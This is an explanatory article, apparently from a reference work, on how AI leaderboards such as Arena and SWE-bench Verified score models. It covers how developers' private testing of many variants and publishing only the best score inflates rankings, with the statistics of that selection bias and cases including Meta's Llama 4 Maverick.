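# Private testing and selective reporting on AI leaderboards

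## How leaderboards score models and what closed evaluation hides

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by their scores on a common test. Most of the models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, though image and video generators have leaderboards too. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that consumers, investors and technology companies treat the rankings as a credible signal of quality. Developers, the companies or groups that build and submit models, therefore benefit from a high rank. They can get one by building a better model, but some leaderboards also let them enter many versions of a model, see the scores before the public does, and publish only the best version. This makes the published score harder to interpret. How much harder depends on how the leaderboard computes its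 scores and how much luck can change them.

### Fixed tests

The older kind of leaderboard gives every model the same fixed set of questions or tasks. Each response is marked by a program or against an answer key, and the score is the average mark, usually the percentage correct. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, works this way, as does SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, each of which a model either solves or fails. A snapshot of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) listed 173 entries, two of which tied for first place at 79.2%, or 396 of the 500 tasks.

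Fixed tests are inexpensive to run, and anyone with access to the items can repeat them. But they become less reliable over time, because items published on the web can end up in the training data for new models, which may then recall answers instead of working them out. Researchers call this contamination. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, also argue that fixed items miss the open-ended, back-and-forth way people use chatbots, and that many hard requests have no single right answer to mark against.

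### Votes between anonymous answers

Their alternative was a live leaderboard, launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena. A visitor types any request, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation until one model seems better, then vote for it, or choose "tie" or "both are bad". The site shows which models wrote the answers only after the vote. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes, and in May 2026 Arena put its total above five million.

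Anonymous users' votes are noisier than expert judgment, but not by much. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students re-judge a sample of the comparisons, fact-checking the answers as they went. The crowd agreed with these experts between 73% and 83% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79% of the time on one pair of models and 90% on the other.

The two main leaderboard designs are fixed items with computed scores and live questions with human votes. Hybrids also exist, such as weekly programming contests, which use new problems with definite right answers.

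Turning votes into a ranking takes some statistics. A plain win percentage would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents, so Arena fits the Bradley–Terry model, a method for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It assigns each AI model a strength, written ξ, and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\xi_B - \xi_A}}$$

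A computer then searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Two models can be compared even if they never faced each other, as long as a chain of common opponents connects them. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

Arena used Elo ratings, the chess system, for its first months before switching to this method. Elo adjusts a player's rating after every game and so gives recent games more weight. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a blog post by LMSYS, the academic group that ran the site at the time, explains that Arena switched because chess players improve and decline while most AI models stay the same. If a model does not change, the order of the votes carries no information and every vote can count equally. The new method also gave more stable ratings.

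The chess scale survived the switch. Chess ratings work in powers of ten, so the first step is to divide each strength ξ, which the formula above uses as a power of e, by the natural logarithm of 10 (about 2.303). Arena multiplies the strengths by 400 and adds 1,000, which it describes as a cosmetic step to bring the numbers into the familiar range of chess ratings. With R for the resulting score, the formula becomes

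$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one in the leader's favor, and a lead of 100 points means that users prefer the leader 64% of the time. For a lead of 10 points, the win rate is 1/(1 + 10^−0.025), or 51.4%, so the leader would win an average of 514 out of every thousand votes between the two models.

Differences of that size determine rankings on the board. Hays and colleagues noted in March 2026 that the first-ranked model beat the twentieth only 58% of the time. By the formula above, that win rate corresponds to a gap of about 56 points over nineteen places, or roughly three points per place.

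The platform now runs separate boards for text, code, images, video and other uses. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since May 2026 it has also counted votes from ordinary chats that the site turns into two-model comparisons. A newer board for agents, meaning models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, uses votes as well as signals such as file downloads and retries. The main text board is still based on the Bradley–Terry score.

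### Sampling error

A score on either kind of board is an estimate. The same model would solve a few more or a few fewer tasks if it were tested on 500 different software tasks of the same sort, and its Arena score would shift if a different few thousand people voted. The standard error is the typical distance between the score from one sample and the score that an unlimited sample would give.

For a pass rate p on N independent tasks, the standard error is

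$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

With p at 0.79 and N at 500, the standard error is about 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, which here gives a range of roughly 75.4% to 82.6%. The 95% means that if the evaluation were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 intervals built this way would contain the true score.

People almost always read the score as a guide to how the model will handle software work in general. For that purpose, the 500 tasks are a sample, and the score depends partly on which tasks were chosen. The same model can also score differently on the same tasks from one run to the next, because language models usually generate text partly at random.

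Developers and researchers have often published scores without error bars. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the statistics for language-model tests and recommended ways of reporting them. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software package for these statistics, warns that a two-point gap between models is often within the noise even on a few thousand items. It also cites Miller's finding that when a test samples the same item repeatedly, the correct standard error can be more than three times the one given by the simple formula.

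The same reasoning applies to votes. If a model has received n votes against equally strong opponents whose own scores are well established, its observed win rate has a standard error of 0.5/√n. Near an even match, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to about seven Arena points, which gives the following figures.

| Votes | Standard error of win rate | Standard error of Arena score | 95% interval |
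|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6 percentage points | about 11 points | about ±22 points |
| 3,000 | 0.9 percentage points | about 6 points | about ±12 points |

These numbers are idealised but close to what happens in practice. Uncertainty about the opponents and lopsided matches would widen them, and ties would narrow them slightly. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) submitted two identical copies of one model to Arena under different labels. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, each with an interval of about 20 points either way, and four other models scored between them. Nothing had gone wrong with the voting, since a 17-point gap is unremarkable between two estimates of that precision.

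Halving the error takes four times the votes. Under the same idealised assumptions, two models would each need more than 9,000 votes before a 10-point lead exceeded the usual 95% margin for a difference. Hays and colleagues put the typical number at thousands to tens of thousands of votes per model, so some 10-point leads exceed that margin and others do not. If two models have 3,000 votes each, their intervals overlap whenever their scores are within about 25 points. Near the top of the March 2026 leaderboard, 25 points would span about eight places in either direction.

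Arena publishes this uncertainty as a confidence interval on each score. Since November 2025, it has also listed two kinds of rank. The raw rank orders models by score and allows no ties. The rank spread gives the best and worst ranks consistent with all the models' confidence intervals. For example, a model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Readers can see from the spread that many neighbouring models are statistically tied. Announcements that a model has "reached number one" normally refer to the raw rank.

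Confidence intervals account only for sampling error. Chiang and colleagues expected their voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, whose tastes may differ from those of other users, and more votes from the same group would not correct for that. Some biases can be measured. When Arena began converting ordinary chats into comparisons, it found that voters in those chats favoured the answer on the left, so it added a term to the Bradley–Terry model to correct for this.

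### What is hidden, and from whom

Closed evaluation is testing that withholds the questions, the models' identities or the results from developers or the public. A test can be closed in one of these respects and open in another, and each kind of secrecy addresses a different problem.

Hiding the questions guards against contamination, since developers cannot train a model on items they have never seen or tune it to their quirks. Arena gets much of the same protection without a secret question bank because its users constantly write new requests that nobody can know in advance. This protection covers only future requests, since the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* gives developers who test unreleased models conversation data from those tests to help them improve.

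Hiding the models' names from voters guards against brand loyalty and makes it harder for a developer's staff or fans to vote for its own models. This works only if the models' responses don't reveal their identities. Arena discards votes from conversations that mention a model's name or its maker's, and since September 2025 it has also removed votes from users whose voting patterns appear statistically abnormal. The anonymity is imperfect, however. Singh and colleagues found out who owned many of the unnamed models on the site by asking the models, although asking disqualified the vote.

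Arena gives each unreleased model its own made-up label as a further layer of anonymity, because the model's existence may be a trade secret. The model is often one of several variants still under development, such as snapshots from different points in training or copies tuned in different ways. These variants make up a noticeable share of the site's traffic. Arena's rules require at least one publicly available model in every comparison and reserve at least 20% of comparisons for public models alone, so up to 80% may include an unreleased one.

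Secrecy about results is harder to judge because its effect depends on who can't see them. If scores are withheld from the developer, it can't use them to decide what to submit next. If they are withheld only from the public, the developer can still use them this way. Companies reasonably want this kind of secrecy because it lets them learn from real users before a launch without having an unfinished product judged as a finished one. Arena's private testing withholds scores only from the public. The site collects votes on the unreleased variant until its score settles, which takes at least 1,000 votes, then shares the result privately with the developer and takes the variant down.

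Once Arena starts testing a public model, it will not pause or stop the test, and it publishes the score whatever the result. A developer can, however, withdraw an unreleased variant during testing. It can also test several variants before making any of them public, subject only to what Arena calls "our system's constraints". If the developer later releases one of them, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. The policy does not call for publishing the scores of the others.

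Even if a developer cannot see the questions beforehand and voters do not know whose model they are judging, the developer still decides how many times to try and which results to publish. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta on Arena before a single release. Stricter secrecy about the questions would not stop a developer from picking a score that was high by luck, because the luck comes from the limited number of tasks or votes. Xu and colleagues point out that private tests are subject to the same luck.

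## Selective disclosure defined, and the record on Arena

Developers with several finished variants of a model have to pick one to release, and votes from real users are good evidence for that choice. The winning variant's score then appears on the public leaderboard as a measure of its quality. Critics of private testing object to using the same votes both to choose the model and to measure it. Defenders see a developer finding its best model and reporting how well it did. The disagreement is easier to follow if the steps have separate names.

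### Terms

Private testing means scoring an unreleased model variant on a leaderboard's own test and giving the result only to the developer. A company that tests a single variant this way, releases it and accepts its public score has tested privately but has not disclosed results selectively.

Private iteration is private testing in rounds. The developer reads the scores from one round, changes the model and submits it again. If voters preferred the variant with longer answers, the next batch may contain several variants with even longer answers. A developer can go through many rounds without publishing anything.

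Selective disclosure is choosing which results to publish after seeing them. On leaderboards it is usually best-of-N, in which a developer tests N variants and publishes only the highest-scoring one. Suppose five variants score 1288, 1295, 1301, 1304 and 1316 in private testing. The developer releases the last one, and the public sees its score but doesn't learn the other four scores or how many variants were tested.

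None of this requires bad intent or, in principle, secrecy. A developer could announce that it had tried 27 variants and released the best, and readers could then allow for the selection. In practice, readers rarely know how many variants were tried.

Leaderboards can block some kinds of selection more easily than others. In *Hello from LMArena*, a 2025 post introducing its new company, Arena promises to publish the score of any tested model that its developer goes on to release. Under that rule, a developer can't release a model and keep a disappointing score off the board. But it can still wait for all its private scores before deciding which variant to release, and so choose which score is published.

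The rule offers no protection when the variants are identical. Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of one model without telling Arena they were the same, and the copies scored 17 points apart. A developer who did this and released the higher-scoring copy would be picking the higher of two scores for a single model.

### Practices that look similar

Training on test answers is a better-known way to get an undeserved score than private testing. *NitiBench+* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of Thai legal questions, lists the two as separate threats to leaderboards. For the first, it cites GSM1k, a private rebuild of a public arithmetic test. Several model families did up to 13% worse on the rebuild than on the original, a sign that they had learned the public questions.

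The Thai benchmark has its own check for models that were trained on its questions. Its makers keep the leaderboard's 500 questions private and compare each model's score on them with its score on a separate validation set. The two scores differed by no more than 0.16 points for the 13 models they tested, so a new model that scored far higher on the validation set would have been trained on that set's questions. The check would not detect a developer who ran thirty variants on the private questions and published only the best result, because none of the variants would have been trained on the answers.

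In vote rigging, someone who wants a particular model to win works out which of the two anonymous answers came from it, then votes for that answer regardless of quality. Singh and colleagues did not investigate vote rigging, but they cite research showing that it takes few resources. Arena's defences include bot detection and limits on the number of votes from one internet address. Best-of-N, by contrast, can make the published score too high even when every vote is honest. Arena also tells developers when a private test begins and which label the model carries, and Singh and colleagues warn that this information could help anyone trying to rig the result.

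Substitution means publishing one model's score and releasing a different model. Even if the score is accurate, the votes are honest, and the developer tested only one variant, the score doesn't describe the model that people can use. Collecting more votes doesn't fix this, because it only makes the estimate for the tested model more precise.

### Counting the private variants

Outsiders could see that companies were testing unreleased models on Arena well before anyone counted those models. On April 29, 2024, Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, described an unexplained model called "gpt2-chatbot" that had appeared on the site and gave impressive answers. About a week later, an error message showed that it was OpenAI's. Counting the models was harder because Arena removed comparisons involving private variants from the data it released.

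*The Leaderboard Illusion*, the audit by Singh and colleagues, came out in April 2025, and the machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted a version of it later that year. Most of its authors work at Cohere, which builds language models. The audit grew out of a complaint by Cohere, which had submitted a model called Aya Expanse in late 2024. Its researchers thought that Arena was showing the model to voters less often than the big companies' proprietary models, and they asked the organisers about it that November. In the discussions that followed, they learned that some developers were testing several variants in private.

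The full audit draws on 2 million battles, Arena's term for two-model comparisons, and covers 243 models from 42 developers. Most of that data concerns other questions, such as which models Arena retired and how users' requests changed over time. The researchers counted private variants using a smaller sample of 5,864 battles, which they collected themselves between January and March 2025.

The researchers identified the models' developers with a script that used the site as a visitor would, about 150 times a day. It first asked both models who they were, sometimes telling them to give only their name and who had trained them. It then asked a trivial question, such as the capital of England, so that the answers would be equally good, and voted for a tie. After the vote, the site displayed the two models' labels, which the researchers could match to the answers. The model labelled "kronus",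 for instance, answered that it was Llama, trained by Meta. If a model consistently named the same developer, the researchers assigned it to that developer. Asking the models who they were disqualified the votes, so the script should not have affected the rankings.

The researchers also collected about 500 battles from the separate board for models that interpret images. Together the two samples produced these counts.

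| Developer | Private variants on the main board | Additional variants on the vision board |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 27 | 16 |
| Google | 10 | 0 |
| Amazon | 7 | 0 |
| Cohere | 4 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 |
| Nvidia | 2 | 0 |
| Alibaba, Reka, StepFun, xAI | 1 each | 0 |
| Unidentified | 14 | 0 |

On the main board, Meta had about half of the variants that the researchers could attribute to a provider, and it had 43 across both boards. The researchers submitted Cohere's variants as part of the audit, to measure how much private testing could raise a score. They say Cohere had never tested privately before.

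Meta ran many of its tests at the same time. On March 12, 2025, three of its variants, labelled goose, deep-inertia and consolidation, appeared 59 times in the 152 battles that the script collected. Singh and colleagues write that Meta tested all 27 variants in March, just before it released its Llama 4 models, although their tables place two of them on the site in February.

Asking a model who made it is an imperfect way to find out. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, the numbers that make up a trained network, and other companies build on them, so a model that calls itself Llama may come from another company. Nvidia's two variants were easy to identify because their answers mentioned Nvidia as well as Llama. Several other labels belonged to Arena's own experimental routers, programs that pass each request to another model. The routers answered that they were ChatGPT or a Google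 model, so the researchers had to recognise them by their labels.

Some of the attributions rest on very few answers. For seven of Meta's 27 variants, labelled unicorn-engine-1 to unicorn-engine-7, the researchers had 18 identifying answers in total, including only one each for two of the variants. If all seven came from another developer, Meta would still have 20, twice as many as Google. Meta's count could also be too low. One of the 14 unidentified variants was called anonymous-engine-1, and the researchers had attributed anonymous-engine-2 to Meta.

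The sample must also have missed some variants. A model that took part in 1% of battles for a single day would have about a 22% chance (0.99^150) of not appearing in 150 random battles. The script ran in the months before a major Meta launch, and Singh and colleagues accept that they may have undercounted developers that had less to release that quarter. They found no private variants from academic labs, but they can't rule out that one of the unidentified models came from a university.

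Even with these weaknesses, the ranking of developers is probably right. If all 14 unidentified variants had been Google's, its total of 24 would still have been below Meta's 27. Arena listed the claims in the audit that it considered wrong and did not include the count of Meta's variants. The abstract of the conference version keeps the number but attributes it to "one provider" without naming Meta.

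The researchers established that Meta tested at least 20 or so variants on Arena and that the public never saw most of the results. They could not see the private scores and did not establish how Meta chose the model it put forward. Meta may have taken the top scorer, or it may have weighed the votes against other tests, cost and safety. The labels also don't show whether Meta changed its variants in response to earlier scores, which would make the testing private iteration, or prepared them all in advance.

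For earlier periods, the evidence is circumstantial. Google reached first place on November 14, 2024 with an experimental version of its Gemini model, lost it to OpenAI on November 20, and regained it the next day with another. Singh and colleagues argue that no developer could build and test a new model in a week, so Google must have been testing several variants at once. Google clearly had more than one variant ready, but we can't tell from this how many it had tried on Arena.

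### The dispute over equal access

Singh and colleagues also argue that Arena favoured a few developers through an unstated policy that let them test many variants at once, while others did not know that they could. Arena denied this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that it had published its policy on unreleased models on March 1, 2024, and that any developer could submit as many public and private variants as it liked, as long as Arena had capacity. Large companies submitted more, it said, because they built more. Arena added that it had run nine pre-release tests for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

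Arena is right that private testing was no secret. In his April 2024 post about gpt2-chatbot, Willison noted that the site's operators had a documented policy of testing unreleased models under anonymised names. In the same reply, Arena promised that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that every developer may test multiple variants, and the version of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, does so. But a developer who read the rules before that change could have learned that private testing existed without realising that it could enter 27 variants at once.

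The nine tests for Cohere are weaker evidence than they first appear. They all took place after the company's researchers had asked about private testing and heard how others used it. They show that Arena accepted tests from a developer that asked, including one that was criticising it, but they can't show that every developer knew to ask. (Arena's nine and the six in the table are not necessarily in conflict, since Arena's count continues past March.)

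The audit's evidence of favouritism also has a gap, because it measures how much each developer used private testing, not what Arena offered them. Use did not simply depend on a developer's size. The researchers identified no private variants from Anthropic or the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had five and three public models respectively on the site during those three months. They identified three from OpenAI, which had nine public models. Perhaps some companies knew about the option and didn't want it. Arena similarly writes in its 2025 post that developers make different choices about how to use human preferences. Academic labs could plausibly have been unaware of private testing, or have had only one finished model to test.

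Private tests use the time of unpaid voters, which is limited. On January 31, 2025, a private Google variant called enigma appeared in 52 of the 152 battles that the script collected. If a single variant can take part in a third of a day's battles, Arena's promise to test everyone's models "as long as we have capacity" depends heavily on how it divides that capacity. Arena does not explain how it does so in its reply or in the 2026 policy. It does say that it shows new models and leading models more often, because users want to try them and new scores settle faster that way.

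Part of the dispute is only about which models count as open. Arena objected that the audit put open models' share at 8.8%, and said the true figure was 40.9%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Singh and colleagues estimate that these received 8.9% of the data and that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, received another 29.7%. Together they received 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

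A more substantial disagreement is whether Arena's rules already prevent selective disclosure. In its first response, on X, Arena wrote that it had designed its policy to stop developers from reporting only their highest score, since it publishes a score only for the model they release. Willison found this disappointing because it didn't address the paper's point. His argument is stronger, since developers can still see their private scores before choosing which model to release.

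At the time of the audit, the rule did even less than it appears to. Arena says it then listed a previously tested model once the model had 2,000 votes, including votes from the testing period. Votes that had helped the developer choose a variant could therefore make up much or all of that variant's first public score. Arena responds that new votes soon erase any advantage. It estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, compared with about 100 in one of the audit's simulations.

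Both sides had something at stake. Eight of the audit's thirteen authors worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies the audit criticises and was unhappy with how Arena had treated its models. Another, Noah Smith, worked partly at the Allen Institute for AI, which also had models on the board. The audit discloses that some of its authors had submitted models to Arena. They published the labels and sample answers behind their attributions so that developers could correct any mistakes.

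Arena depends on the developers it ranks. It was turning from a university project into a company during the dispute, and soon raised $100 million. Later in 2025 it began selling AI Evaluations, a testing service whose intended customers include model developers. Arena therefore has a reason to keep private testing attractive to large developers, though this doesn't make its figures wrong.

Few later figures are available. In an anniversary post in April 2025, Arena reported that it had evaluated more than 400 models and run more than 300 pre-release evaluations. It began testing unreleased models in March 2024, so it averaged a little over 20 of these evaluations a month. The audit's table adds up to 89 variants in three months, or about 30 a month, which is plausible for a busy quarter. Arena did not break its total down by developer, so readers can't use it to check the claim that a few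 companies did most of the testing.

The practice has continued. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on Arena under the codename "summit" before releasing it. Researchers still lack complete logs of privately tested candidates, so *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) assumes the number of hidden tries to estimate how far they could change published rankings.

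### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known controversy over a private variant on Arena began a few weeks before the audit appeared and was mainly about substitution. On April 5, 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick. In its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta cited an Arena score of 1417, which put Maverick in second place, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

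The score belonged to a different model from the one people could download. Interconnects' *Llama 4*, a newsletter essay on the launch, reports that users had noticed Maverick behaving very differently on Arena than elsewhere. Meta itself attributed the 1417 to "an experimental chat version", which it described elsewhere in its materials as "optimized for conversationality". This version was listed on Arena as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental.

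Arena responded within three days. In a statement that Willison reproduces, it said that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. It released more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles so anyone could read the answers and see how people had voted. It also promised to tighten its policy and added the downloadable version of Maverick to the site, where it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o, which the experimental version had beaten.

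Meta did not apologise. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) quotes Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel as saying that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one "also performs well on LMArena". Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran Meta's work on generative AI, said a separate rumour that the company had trained its models on test questions was "simply not true". He attributed the uneven quality users were seeing to early technical problems with running the models.

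Meta did label the entry as experimental and mention the chat version in the same sentence as the score. The Verge notes that Arena's rules did not explicitly forbid what Meta had done. But the label did not tell readers what they most needed to know, that they could not get the model with the high score. Willison, who had been impressed by the second-place ranking and missed the small print, told The Verge that the score was worthless to him: "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on."

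Accounts of the episode often mention the 27 private variants, and Meta may well have used some of those tests to find a version that voters liked. But Singh and colleagues do not identify which of the 27, if any, became the experimental entry. Meta could have caused the same confusion after testing a single variant, or avoided it after testing 27 by releasing exactly the model it had listed. Rules that require the tested and released models to match would have prevented the confusion over Maverick without limiting the number of private tests.

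Yann LeCun, Meta's longtime chief AI scientist, discussed Llama 4's benchmark results in an interview with the *Financial Times* as he left the company. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes him as saying that the "results were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes more of the passage, in which he says the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results".

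This is a significant admission from someone so senior, and it suggests that the problem went beyond Arena. If a company reports one variant's score on a coding test and another's on a chat test, readers will assume that a single model is good at both, when there may be no such model. In the quoted remarks, LeCun doesn't say which benchmarks he meant, how many variants the team tried on each, or whether he saw the work at first hand. His remarks are also compatible with Al-Dahle's denial, since a team can use different models for different benchmarks without training any of them on the answers.

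## How choosing the best of several noisy scores inflates the result

Arena and its critics agree that when a developer tests several variants and publishes the highest score, that score is too high on average. Their estimates of the excess range from about 11 to about 100 points. A case in which the variants' scores differ only by luck helps explain why the estimates vary so much.

### Equally good variants

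Suppose a developer has N variants that users like equally well. All of them have the same true score, μ, meaning the score that an unlimited number of votes would give. Each private test returns μ plus an error, ε, which is as likely to be positive as negative and has a typical size of one standard error. If the developer publishes the highest score, the public sees

$$\text{published score} = \mu + \max(\varepsilon_1, \ldots, \varepsilon_N)$$

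The error in a single score averages zero, so a developer who tests only one variant gets a fair score on average, but the largest of several errors averages more than zero. With two variants, the larger error equals the average of the two errors, which is zero in the long run, plus half the distance between them. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, that distance averages 2/√π, or about 1.13, standard errors. Publishing the higher score therefore adds half of that, about 0.56 standard errors, on average.

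For more variants, let Φ(x) be the chance that one error is below x, with x measured in standard errors. The chance that all N errors are below x is Φ(x) multiplied by itself N times. From this it follows that the largest error averages

$$c(N) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left[\Phi(x) - \Phi(x)^N\right] dx$$

standard errors, and so

$$\text{selection bias} = c(N) \times SE$$

Singh and colleagues use the same integral to prove that the bias is positive for any distribution of errors with a finite average, as long as the scores vary at all. The bell curve affects only the size of the bias. Wherever Φ(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1, raising it to a power of two or more makes it smaller, so the integral is positive.

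The name "winner's curse" comes from auctions. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) derives the formula for bidders competing for an item that is worth the same to all of them. The bidder who overestimates its value the most wins, and so tends to pay too much. A bidder with a more precise estimate is less likely to win. Among ten bidders, one with a perfect estimate wins only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions (1 in 2⁹). Likewise, a model with so many votes that its score is almost exact would rarely finish first among ten equally good models if the other nine had noisy scores.

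The bias is smaller when the variants differ in quality. The winner's error can't exceed the largest of the N errors, so luck adds at most c(N) standard errors to the published score on average. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) gives a version of this result for scores that build up over time.

### How many points this is worth on Arena

As calculated earlier, an Arena score has a standard error of 347.4/√n points after n votes, or about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. Multiplying the standard error by c(N) gives the average amount by which the highest score among N equally good variants exceeds their true score.

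| Variants tested | c(N) | Excess at 1,000 votes each | Excess at 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 points | 7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 21 points | 12 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

A developer with 50 equally good variants and 3,000 votes on each would gain about 14 points (2.25 × 6.34). With 27 variants and 1,000 votes on each, the gain would be about 22 points (2.00 × 10.99).

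Each additional variant adds less to the inflation than the one before. Going from one variant to two adds 0.56 standard errors, about as much as going from 10 to 35. The number of votes often matters more than the number of variants. Six variants with 1,000 votes each produce about the same inflation as 50 variants with 3,000 votes each.

These are averages, but with many variants the inflation is fairly predictable. The published score falls below the true score only if every variant's error is negative, and with 27 variants the chance of that is about one in 134 million. If each variant received 1,000 votes, the best score of the 27 would be between 14 and 32 points too high nine times out of ten.

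Users would barely notice a 22-point difference. If two models really differed by that much, users would prefer the better one 53% of the time. But scores near the top of the board are close together. In March 2026 they were roughly three points apart, so an extra 22 points would have moved a model up about seven places.

The 22 points are not an estimate of what Meta gained from testing 27 variants, because outsiders don't know whether the variants were equally good, how many votes each received, or whether Meta released the top scorer. The figure also describes the inflation at the moment of selection, before new votes start to reduce it.

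### Shared questions and separate votes

The calculation so far treats each variant's error as independent. On a fixed test the errors are correlated, because all the variants answer the same questions. If the 500 tasks in a software test happen to suit one developer's models, all of its variants score too high. This shared error averages out to zero across tests, and it doesn't add to the selection bias because it doesn't affect which variant scores highest.

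Only the part of the error that differs between variants matters. If any two variants' errors have a correlation of ρ, a number that is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones, the formula becomes

$$\text{selection bias} = c(N) \times SE \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

A model that solves 79% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points on its score. With 27 equally good variants and independent errors, the best score would be about 3.6 points too high. A correlation of 0.5 between the errors would reduce this inflation to 2.6 points, a correlation of 0.8 would reduce it to 1.6 points, and a correlation of 0.95 would reduce it to 0.8 points. Correlation therefore makes a large difference when variants behave alike, and researchers have to measure how alike real variants are.

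Publishing the higher of two scores inflates the result less when the variants tend to solve the same tasks. If two variants would each solve 79% of all such tasks in the long run and their successes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 166 of the 500 tasks, with one solving a task that the other failed. Publishing the higher score would then add an average of 1.0 percentage point. Two closely related variants might disagree on only 50 tasks. The other 450 would affect both scores equally, and the average gain would be 0.56 points. If they disagreed on 10 tasks, it would be 0.25 points.

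If two identical copies of a model always gave the same answers, they would get the same score, and submitting both would gain the developer nothing. In practice, even identical copies usually give slightly different answers from one run to the next. This variation affects each copy's score separately, so a developer can still benefit from submitting both and reporting the higher score, even on a fixed test.

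Xu and colleagues study the same effect across whole public leaderboards, with entries from many developers. In their formula, the bias is the expected maximum of a set of correlated errors divided by the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks. They estimate the bias by repeatedly drawing random samples of a leaderboard's tasks and re-ranking the models on each sample. This method preserves any correlation between the models' errors because each sample uses the same tasks for every model.

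The estimated excess for the two leaders on SWE-bench Verified is 0.90 points, which would lower the leading score from 79.2% to 78.3%. Thirteen models had overlapping plausible ranks at the top. If they were equally good and their errors were independent, the formula would give an excess of about 3 points. The actual estimate is less than a third of that, partly because the models were tested on the same tasks and partly because some are probably better than others. The estimate also leaves out run-to-run luck, because the method treats each model's recorded answers as fixed.

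An excess of 0.90 points is small, but models often take the lead by similarly small margins. Xu and colleagues report that the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, seven of them by less than 0.90 points. Across 14 benchmarks, they estimated that the first-place score was inflated by 0.09 to 3.86 points. The two largest estimates, 3.86 and 3.07, came from benchmarks with only 50 tasks each.

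They also showed the effect directly by randomly splitting each benchmark's tasks into two halves. They used one half to find the leader, then looked up the same model's score on the other half. Over 200 splits of each of the 14 benchmarks, the leader's score on the first half was off by an average of 2.38 points. Half a benchmark is noisier than a whole one, so the error on the full leaderboards should be smaller by a factor of about 1.4.

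Different visitors judge each variant on Arena, using their own requests rather than a shared set of questions and comparing it with whichever opponents the site draws. Hays and colleagues call this the "lottery ticket" effect, because every copy of a model gets its own random draw of votes and so another chance at a lucky score. Errors in the variants' scores should therefore be close to independent, even when the variants are identical.

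The variants' scores are probably not completely independent. They all depend on the estimated strengths of the same opponents, and if voters in a particular week unusually favored long answers, all the variants that write long answers would benefit. Adding an entry also changes the competition, because the other models are now compared with it. Hays and colleagues prove that this change has only a small effect on any model's chance of winning, and that the effect shrinks as votes accumulate.

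New requests protect Arena against contamination, but they also mean that two variants of a model are never tested on quite the same requests. For a given standard error, a developer choosing among similar variants can therefore gain more from luck on Arena than on a fixed set of questions.

### The Aya experiment

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model with 8 billion parameters, to Arena. They stopped at two to avoid taking up too much of the voters' time.

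They also entered two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, to imitate what a developer would do. Both had been serious candidates for release, and each slightly outperformed the other on some of Cohere's internal benchmarks.

The table gives the scores with their published 95% margins. Dividing the width of each interval by 3.92 gives the standard error, and we can use the two standard errors to work out how large a gap chance alone would produce between equally good models.

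| | Identical 8B copies | Different 32B variants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score | 1069 (±19/23) | 1097 (±29/25) |
| Lower score | 1052 (±21/22) | 1059 (±18/23) |
| Gap | 17 points | 38 points |
| Other models between them | 4 | 9 |
| Average gap from chance alone | about 12 points | about 14 points |
| How often chance alone gives a gap this large | about 27% of the time | about 3% of the time |

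Chance explains the whole gap between the identical copies' scores. Each score has a standard error of about 11 points, which is what the formula gives for roughly 1,000 votes, so more than a quarter of such pairs would end up at least 17 points apart.

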